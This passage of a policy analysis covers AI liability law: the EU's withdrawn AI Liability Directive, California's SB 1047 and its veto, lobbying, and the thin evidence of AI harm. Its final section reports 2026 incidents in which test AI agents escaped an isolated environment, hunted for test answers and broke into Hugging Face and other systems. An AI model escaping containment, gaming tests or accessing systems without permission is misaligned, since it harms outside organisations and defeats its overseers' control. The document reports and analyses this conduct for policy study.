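Denmark came closest to making a competitiveness argument. It wanted the directive to cover only high-risk AI, because a wider presumption would push the makers of other systems to pay for safeguards designed for high-risk ones.

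The directive had some support besides Poland's. Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden were more sympathetic to its aims, according to Nannini, but they also found it too complex.

### US pressure, simplification or deadlock

The proposal was in trouble long before the Paris summit. According to France's comments, most governments, including France, expressed serious reservations about continuing at a meeting on 17 May 2024. In October, Bertuzzi (2024) wrote in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU's AI Liability Directive* that the directive's future was at serious risk. Several governments questioned its value again on 11 November, as MLex reported in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*.

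France, Italy, Denmark, Belgium, Czechia and Austria all had doubts about the directive in the autumn of 2024, and they could have blocked it if all six had voted no. It needed the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, and these six have nearly 37 percent. A government that criticises a draft may still accept an amended version, but the Commission had good reason to expect no agreement.

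However, this doesn't explain why the Commission acted in February 2025. It had updated the text in July 2024, after most governments had expressed reservations. It also still listed the proposal as pending in the leaked draft, so something changed in the last few days before it acted.

The simplification agenda has the same problem, because it also predates the draft. In that draft the Commission planned to withdraw a proposal on access to financial data because it would burden companies and conflict with "the Commission goal of simplification", but for the AI directive it gave only the lack of agreement as a reason. Virkkunen, however, denied that the United States had influenced the decision and said that the aim was to improve competitiveness by cutting bureaucracy, according to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*.

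American pressure fits the timing better, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Vance spoke on the day the Commission adopted the programme, so his speech is unlikely to have caused the decision, though US officials could have raised the subject privately beforehand. The Commission also made a late decision to move the regulation on patents, which Parliament had already approved, from the pending list to the withdrawals. It had warned in the draft that it would add more proposals, so some late changes would have happened even without the summit.

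Nannini reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, publicly defended it on the day his colleagues decided to withdraw it. This suggests that the Commission was divided and decided late, but it doesn't explain why the Commission chose withdrawal.

The Commission most likely withdrew the directive because it was looking for proposals to drop and the deadlock made this one an easy choice. American pressure may have affected the timing, but only internal documents from the week before 11 February could settle that. Wölken went to court to get documents of this kind.

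### Whether liability deters innovation

Liability can discourage innovation by making risky products more expensive to sell, so companies may abandon them. It can also encourage innovation by making safety more valuable, so companies may invest in safer designs and customers may be more willing to buy the products.

When the Commission proposed the directive in 2022, it estimated that the directive would add between about €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market by reducing legal uncertainty for companies and increasing people's trust in AI. The estimate came from economic models, and nobody can check it now that the Commission has withdrawn the directive. In 2025, however, the Commission presented the withdrawal as help for the same industry.

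The best evidence on how liability affects innovation comes from other industries, because nobody has measured its effect on AI developers in a comparable way. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared American manufacturers that faced different expected liability costs in the 1980s. Higher liability costs went with more research and more new products at low and moderate levels, but with less of both at very high levels. For the average company in the sample, liability was associated with a 15 percent increase in research and development spending as a share of sales. These are correlations, and companies with riskier products may need more research anyway.

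*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, studies American states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, for example by capping damages. To help isolate the effect of these reforms, it compares changes in medical device patenting in those states with changes in states that kept their laws the same. Patenting fell by about 14 percent where liability was limited, mostly in fields where patients sue most often. A plausible reason is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits buy fewer devices that make treatment safer. The reforms had no apparent effect on the most valuable patents.

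*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the same economists, found the opposite effect. By around 1990, Teflon-coated jaw implants had harmed thousands of American patients. The manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won almost all the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting in implants then fell by more than a third compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such suits.

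The two medical studies correspond to different parts of the AI industry. The doctors resemble businesses that use AI, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic model. Liability for mistakes gives these businesses a reason to pay for more reliable models and gives developers a reason to build them. DuPont resembles the developer of a general-purpose model that thousands of companies build on. The developer may earn little from a medical chatbot but face large claims if the chatbot harms patients, so it may forbid medical uses.

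The analogy with DuPont has limits. DuPont could drop implants without much loss because they were a tiny part of its business. AI developers earn much of their money by selling models to other companies, so they are more likely to restrict a few dangerous uses than to leave the market. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in AI, where companies often keep their methods secret. And a developer that feared European courts could delay a model's release in Europe without doing any less research, which would hurt European customers but would not show up in studies like these.

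These studies are also more relevant to strong liability than to the AI Liability Directive, which kept fault liability, and European courts usually award far less than American juries. If the pattern that Viscusi and Moore found holds for AI, the directive would probably have fallen in the range where liability does no harm to innovation or slightly encourages it. The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that withdrawing the directive made Europe more competitive, though it gives more support to fears about rules that would expose suppliers to very large and unpredictable claims.

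### Attempts to revive the rules

In their April 2025 letter, Voss and Benifei asked the Commission to include an updated liability proposal in its next package of digital legislation. The AI proposals the Commission presented that November concentrated on simplification. In March 2026, Parliament's committees backed delaying some of the AI Act's rules, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

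The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 revived calls in Parliament for a new liability law, but Virkkunen still considered the AI Act sufficient. If the Commission changes its mind, it will still need the support of member states' governments. Frattone suggests separate liability rules for particular uses of AI, which governments might accept more easily because they would interfere less with national tort law.

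## Industry opposition and California's SB 1047

There is little public evidence of lobbying on the EU's directive, but the fight over California's SB 1047 is much better documented because companies wrote open letters and the legislature published each set of amendments. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. Technology companies, investors and trade associations campaigned against it, but both houses passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

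### What the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) such a model at a cost of more than $10 million. According to Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, no public model was that large in the spring of 2024.

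The bill would have required developers to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", test whether a model could cause a "critical harm", and keep the ability to shut down the models they controlled. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also qualified.

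### How the liability provisions changed

The versions of the bill from March to August would have let only the attorney general sue a developer for endangering the public. Employees could have sued over retaliation for whistleblowing. Victims would have had no right to sue under the bill, but they would have kept any existing claims under ordinary tort law.

Under the March text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in the finished model. If it could not, it had to adopt a list of safeguards. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. These penalties did not require any harm to have occurred,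 but court orders, such as an order to delete the model, required harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener's amendments of 16 April softened the enforcement section of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024). They let the attorney general choose whether to sue, where the earlier wording had required a lawsuit. They also limited joint liability for penalties, which had applied to all defendants, to affiliated companies that had arranged their corporate structure to escape paying.

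In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed the option for developers to avoid the bill's other duties by certifying a model as harmless. Every developer of a covered model would now need a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

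The largest changes came in August, in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", which returned the bill to the ordinary standard of fault liability. Suppose a developer runs the best available tests of whether its model could help somebody make a pathogen, and the results are inconclusive. Under the June text, the developer might have had to hold the model back because it could not give the required assurance. Under the August text, a court would have asked whether the developer had done what a careful company would do. A separate clause still prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

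The August text also told courts what to consider when they judged a developer's care:

- the quality of its safety plan
- how faithfully it had followed the plan
- how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

None of these was conclusive. A developer could have followed a good plan and still lost, or had a poor plan and won.

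| Version | What the developer owed | When the attorney general could seek penalties | When a court could order the developer to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Safeguards, unless it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities | After any violation | After harm or an imminent threat |
| June | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | After any violation | After harm or an imminent threat |
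| August (final) | Reasonable care | After a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat | After any violation |

The August amendments to SB 1047 restricted penalties, but the final text let the attorney general ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop something, at any time. Penalties did not require a catastrophe, since one injury was enough if a violation had caused it. People often describe the amendments, inaccurately, as the end of lawsuits before harm. For example, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, says the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred.

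The bill's penalties were small compared with the harms it covered. The August text based them on the cost of computing power alone, so a developer that had spent $100 million on computing would have owed at most $10 million for a first violation, or 2 percent of the smallest financial loss that counted as a critical harm. The more serious threat was the attorney general's power to recover damages, including punitive damages. The bill would also have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers.

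### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic had more influence on the August version of the bill than any other company whose requests are public. The July version would have let the attorney general seek large penalties even when nobody had been harmed. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless the legislature changed this. It wanted companies to decide what went into their safety plans and the state to hold them responsible if a catastrophe occurred.

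Anthropic's main argument was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It argued that a state agency with no experience building AI models could easily prescribe the wrong tests.

Anthropic argued that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortcoming materially contributed to the harm, even when somebody else misused the model. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, it wrote, a court would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way of preventing this. But developers can train an AI model to refuse.

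The legislature accepted many of Anthropic's requests. It made the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care, abolished a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and deleted rules on uniform pricing and the penalty of perjury for false certifications. It also set a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuned models and required developers to publish their plans, with redactions. It rejected others. Cloud companies still had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and developers still had to report incidents within 72 hours, not the 15 days Anthropic wanted. The catch-all clause in the definition of critical harm also stayed.

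Anthropic had criticised the "reasonable assurance" requirement as too prescriptive, but the amendments it listed did not include the change to "reasonable care". Brookings thinks false claims about "reasonable assurance" probably helped to get it removed.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It believed the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, but was not certain. It thought the remaining provision for injunctions before harm occurred could still allow overreach, though much less than before.

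### The opponents' case and the supporters' replies

Most of the industry stayed opposed. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, which were concerned that the bill might hamper innovation. It lists Elon Musk as a cautious supporter alongside Anthropic. The trade associations against the bill included the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and TechNet. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also backed it.

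#### Guarantees and prison

CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy page published after the veto, says SB 1047 would have made developers "guarantee" that their models would never cause certain harms, with liability "regardless of culpability". Both statements are wrong about the final text, which required reasonable care. The earlier version did not require a guarantee either; according to Brookings, it expressly said that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

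CalChamber had a better argument about how reasonable care would apply to biological or nuclear weapons. It asked when releasing a model would ever be reasonable if the developer could not exclude a small chance of mass deaths. Courts routinely decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions. But they have little experience with tiny chances of enormous harm, so a developer's lawyers could not have predicted with much confidence how a court would rule.

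The startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the false claim that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The bill did then require certifications under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means willfully stating something one knows to be untrue. In a letter to Wiener of 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued more carefully that executives would have to swear to judgements about uncertain risks. It said their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the documents less informative. The legislature removed the perjury provision later that month.

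#### Startups

Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. This misread the definition of a developer, which covered only those who trained or fine-tuned a model with very large amounts of computing power. The original developer remained responsible for smaller modifications. The firm also pointed out that several AI startups had raised well over $100 million, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to a company's funding.

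The firm had a point about fine-tuning. When it wrote, the fine-tuning threshold was a number of operations with no minimum cost. Because computing gets cheaper every year, a company could eventually have crossed the threshold on a modest budget. The August amendment solved this by adding the $10 million minimum. *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi's long commentary in favour of the bill, notes that the state could later change the number of operations but not the dollar amounts. Only a new law could have extended the bill to cheaper models.

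#### Open models and misuse by other people

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, feared SB 1047's requirement that they be able to shut a model down. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that this "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI because a developer cannot recall a model from other people's computers. By then, the bill limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled, but another phrase still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings therefore hesitates to call her claim a misrepresentation. The final text removed the ambiguity.

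Developers of open models did face a liability risk, however. Brookings reports that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless in itself. Brookings adds that a jury might reach the same conclusion under existing tort law, so the bill would have changed open developers' position less than they feared.

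CalChamber compared the bill to making an engine designer pay for any dangerous car that someone later built around the engine. The comparison leaves out that the developer had to have violated the bill and that its model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the critical harm. But CalChamber was right that a developer could have been responsible for what a stranger did with its model, even if the stranger had fine-tuned it on weapons data. Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason.

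#### New liability or old

Wiener maintained that developers were already liable under existing law, and Brookings agrees that SB 1047 largely clarified what reasonable care meant. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill created new civil liability. Both were partly right. Victims can already sue a careless developer whose model contributes to mass deaths, and the August text used the same standard. But the bill would also have let the state sue, allowed it to act before anyone was hurt, and added penalties that do not exist in tort law.

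#### The role of the federal government

OpenAI opposed the bill mostly over who should regulate AI. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that it supported federal regulation, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work. Wiener replied that OpenAI did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

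Some members of Congress from Wiener's own party agreed with OpenAI. Eight California Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August with serious concerns about the bill. Four days later, two of them wrote to the speaker of the Assembly to explain why the amendments had not changed their minds. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the tests and standards the bill relied on barely existed, and that there was too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials for making weapons. They supported whistleblower protections and a proposed public computing cluster, and they praised the new reporting requirements. Zoe Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House committee with jurisdiction over AI, so her opposition could not be attributed simply to the companies' interests.

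Supporters had a strong reply to the complaint that the bill was burdensome. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect them from theft. The Assembly committee called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous" because they largely matched what developers already claimed to do, although the bill would have let the attorney general enforce them.

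### The votes and the veto

The bill passed every vote by a wide margin, but opposition grew. It passed its first committee 9 to 0 in April and the Senate 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). An Assembly committee approved it 9 to 1 in July. The full Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

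Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. He began his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than their actual danger. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people used a model. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

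Newsom rejected some of the industry's arguments. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, thought a California-only law might well be justified, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he appointed a group of experts, including Li, to advise on it.

In his veto message, Newsom did not object to the attorney general's lawsuits, the damages or the standard of care, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". His objection to the size threshold had some merit, because no regulator could have extended the bill to cheaper models. Taken literally, though, it was an argument for a broader bill, which most of the opponents would have liked even less. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which also singles out the largest developers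 but relies on transparency instead of liability, so the threshold alone cannot have decided the veto.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with two thirds of each house. That meant 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

### Why opposition is easier to organise than support

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. A liability rule for frontier AI is an extreme case. The companies that would pay know who they are, have lawyers and lobbyists, and can estimate what the rule would cost them. The people it would compensate, such as the victims of a future cyberattack, do not know that they will be victims, so they cannot testify at a hearing as a bereaved family can after an accident.

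Such rules usually need someone to act on behalf of the people who would benefit. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics". Wiener and the three sponsoring groups did this for SB 1047 and got it through both houses.

The theory fits the companies less well. Many of the loudest opponents, such as Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, had little reason to expect lawsuits under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had investments in nearly 100 AI firms, many of which depend on models that larger companies train. If fear of liability led those companies to stop releasing open models, the startups would lose a cheap and important input. A liability rule can therefore hurt a much larger group than the companies that could be sued, and that group has its own reasons to organise against it.

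The bill would certainly have covered Anthropic, which still leaned towards supporting it. Anthropic already had a safety plan and considered the requirements manageable, so the law would have burdened it less than a competitor without a plan. Lofgren and Eshoo were wary of this effect and warned that a few large firms might influence the rules to protect their position.

### How much lobbying explains

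SB 1047 passed the legislature despite industry opposition, but that opposition helped change the bill. Several of the August amendments closely match a letter Anthropic had sent three weeks earlier, and Brookings found that others responded to misleading claims from opponents. Most of the provisions removed were advance regulation, such as the new agency and penalties that did not require harm. The bill kept liability after a catastrophe, but with a weaker standard of care than in the June version.

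The concessions did not win over many critics. CalChamber said the amendments touched only the edges of the bill, and the number of senators voting no rose from one in May to nine in August. Some of those senators may have been reacting to the letters from Congress or the publicity rather than directly to companies.

Lobbying's influence on the veto is harder to judge. Newsom's complaint about size and cost and his preference for regulating uses over models both appear in CalChamber's case against the bill. But at a Berkeley conference in May 2024, before most of the public letters, he had already warned against over-regulating AI. The companies may have persuaded him earlier in private, or he may have agreed with them from the start, since the AI industry matters to California's economy and tax revenue. No public document shows which. Still, it seems unlikely that he would have vetoed a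 popular bill from his own party if the state's largest technology companies had supported it.

The AI industry's political spending has grown since the veto. OpenAI's federal lobbying had already risen from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, though these figures exclude lobbying in California. In August 2025, 11 months after the veto, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Meta announced its own campaign group for California the same month. This money came too late to affect SB 1047, but it makes sponsoring a similar bill politically riskier. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

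## Disputes over evidence of harm

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wanted evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. Lofgren and Eshoo had also complained of too little evidence. All three doubted that the models were dangerous enough to justify the law. Czechia told other EU governments that it could not judge the AI Liability Directive without experience of real cases, but its doubt was about whether courts were failing people injured by AI.

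A legislator who bans a toxic chemical mainly needs to know that it is toxic. Ordinary tort law already applies to AI, so a legislator who changes liability law for AI needs to know both that AI causes harm and that injured people are losing cases they ought to win, or never bringing them.

### Why the record is thin

Court judgments would be the best evidence, but there are few of them, which is partly why Jake Moffatt's win against Air Canada is famous. Most civil suits settle before trial, and the parties usually keep the terms confidential, so legislators can see that somebody complained but not how strong the claim was or what it was worth. Character.AI and Google, for example, agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits over chatbots without publishing the terms.

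Arbitration hides other disputes. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 required American consumers to take most disputes to a private arbitrator unless they opted out in time. An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent and is rarely made public. Arbitration clauses bind only people who accepted them, so a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot can still go to court.

Nobody keeps a complete count of AI incidents. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, but most other AI systems have no similar reporting requirement. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies heavily on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists do not hear about.

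A shortage of cases might mean that AI rarely injures anyone, or that victims cannot afford to prove what happened inside a model. The European Commission based its proposed directive on the second explanation, but opponents could cite the same lack of lawsuits as a sign that the directive was unnecessary.

There is no record of an AI catastrophe, and a few years without one are weak evidence about the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 percent a year, there would still be about a 66 percent chance of four years without one. Those years do not show that the risk is high, either, and as models change, each year becomes a less reliable guide to the next.

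### The Commission's impact assessment

The European Commission published an impact assessment with the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It compared three options. The first would ease the burden of proof, the second would also introduce strict liability with compulsory insurance for particularly risky uses, and the third would ease the burden of proof first and leave strict liability for a later review. The Commission chose the third.

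Much of the Commission's evidence concerned businesses. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, 43 percent of European companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started named liability as an external obstacle, making it the most frequently named one. The Commission also estimated that EU-level action would raise the value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7 percent, on top of the gain it expected in the AI market.

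The survey only weakly supports the directive. A company that worries about liability may be unsure what the law requires, and clearer rules would then help. But it may just be afraid of being sued, and a directive that made suits easier to win would not reassure it. Neither the survey nor the trade estimate measures how many injured people had failed to get compensation.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a positive opinion with comments. This meant the analysis was good enough to proceed, but it did not establish that AI had harmed people. Hacker's 2024 study for Parliament was more critical, finding that the Commission had not explored all the options and had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability.

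The Commission knew that its evidence was incomplete. The directive would have set up a monitoring programme to collect information, including on incidents involving AI, before the review of strict liability. When the Commission withdrew the directive, it also gave up this plan to gather the evidence that critics had found missing.

### California's expert report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

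The group thought policymakers could act before anyone had observed harm. It counted simulations, adversarial testing, modelling and historical comparisons as evidence, and pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do extensive damage. It was uncertain whether people who predict the most extreme AI risks are right, but warned that the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious if they are. It also thought that evidence of risks from weapons and from loss of control had grown in the three months since its draft.

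Its historical cases included tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies knew more about their products' dangers than they told the public. The group therefore recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, outside assessments and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

The report took no position on particular bills and did not recommend changing the standard of care or the burden of proof, though it supported legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Legislators could therefore cite it to justify acting before a catastrophe, but not to justify choosing liability as the means.

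### Waiting for harm or acting first

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, described an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared.

People who would rather wait argue, with good reason, that legislators who write rules for a harm nobody has seen may describe the wrong one. The EU's drafters mostly had finished products in mind, such as recruitment software and delivery drones, but the most serious incidents of 2026 came from models that developers were still testing. Judges decide cases after learning the facts, and they can adjust negligence law gradually. A bad precedent can also be easier to escape than a bad statute, though a higher court may take years to overturn it.

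The argument for acting early is that liability is supposed to make companies more careful before anything goes wrong. A rule passed after a catastrophe cannot have prevented it, and legislatures seldom apply new liability rules to past events, so the victims would probably have to sue under the old law. Supporters add that a pure liability rule imposes little burden if the harm never occurs. This is only partly true, because companies would still pay for insurance and legal advice, and some might withhold useful models.

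The disagreement is largely about whether small accidents will come before large ones. If they do, and the public hears about them, legislators can wait and learn from them while the harm is still tolerable. But if the first serious accident might be a catastrophe, a rule adopted only after proof of harm could come too late to prevent it.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system reached internal datasets and several credentials, and investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and reported the break-in to the police. It found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, and it did not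 know whose agents had broken in.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and went looking for the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

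California alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

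At the end of July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe, only a few accounts on other services that its models had entered with exposed credentials. It disclosed more cases over the next three months. In September, it apologised to Australia and named four government agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). By early October, it had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity (Ruberry, 2026, *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*). Later that month, it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

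Other developers have had similar accidents. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an essay from the AI law think tank LawAI, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. It adds that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, also during testing. When California sued OpenAI, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

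Most of what the public knows about harm from AI agents comes from the companies whose agents caused it. In September, OpenAI published six reports of troubling model behaviour along with a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

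Accounts of the July attack also conflict on how OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The difference matters for a negligence claim, because a company that missed the escape for days would find it harder to show that it had monitored its tests with reasonable care.

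California's new reporting law would probably not have filled the gap. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and a break-in that hurts nobody qualifies only if it at least materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI thinks the Hugging Face attack probably did not meet that threshold. Even when an incident qualifies, developers have to submit only a short description, without logs or other underlying data.

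### Who has sued and who has paid

As of early December 2026, no organisation that the agents broke into is publicly known to have sued a developer or received compensation from one. Delangue said in July that he would not sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He wanted $100 million of computing power and complete records of the agents' actions. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. It did give Hugging Face access to a programme that lets security teams use its models for defence.

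The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

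LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer system without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it also cites AB 316, the 2025 law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even under AB 316, OpenAI can still argue that nobody at the company knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's systems. A court would then have to decide whether running the test and knowing what its models could do is enough to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

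Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its safety practices. It also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

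Bonta is asking for an order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000, though a different count could produce a much larger sum. Restitution returns money that a company improperly obtained, so it would do little for a business that spent money cleaning up after a break-in. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) says the hacked company currently pays for the cleanup.

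### How far the incidents answer the objection

The incidents largely settle whether developers can lose control of AI agents and whether those agents can harm outsiders. They also weaken the defence, plausible before July, that a developer could not have foreseen an agent with strong hacking skills leaving a test environment and breaking into another company. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, *Time*, 2026) called the attack the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long worried about.

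Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are weaker evidence that existing law fails victims. California's computer crime law already lets the owner of a hacked system sue for its losses, including the cost of checking what the intruder changed. Hugging Face might win such a case, or lose it because the law covers only acts done "knowingly", but it has chosen not to sue. It may have commercial reasons, since it hosts models for the whole industry and investigated the attack together with OpenAI. A legislator who agrees with Czechia could reasonably say that the courts have not yet had a chance to show whether existing law is adequate.

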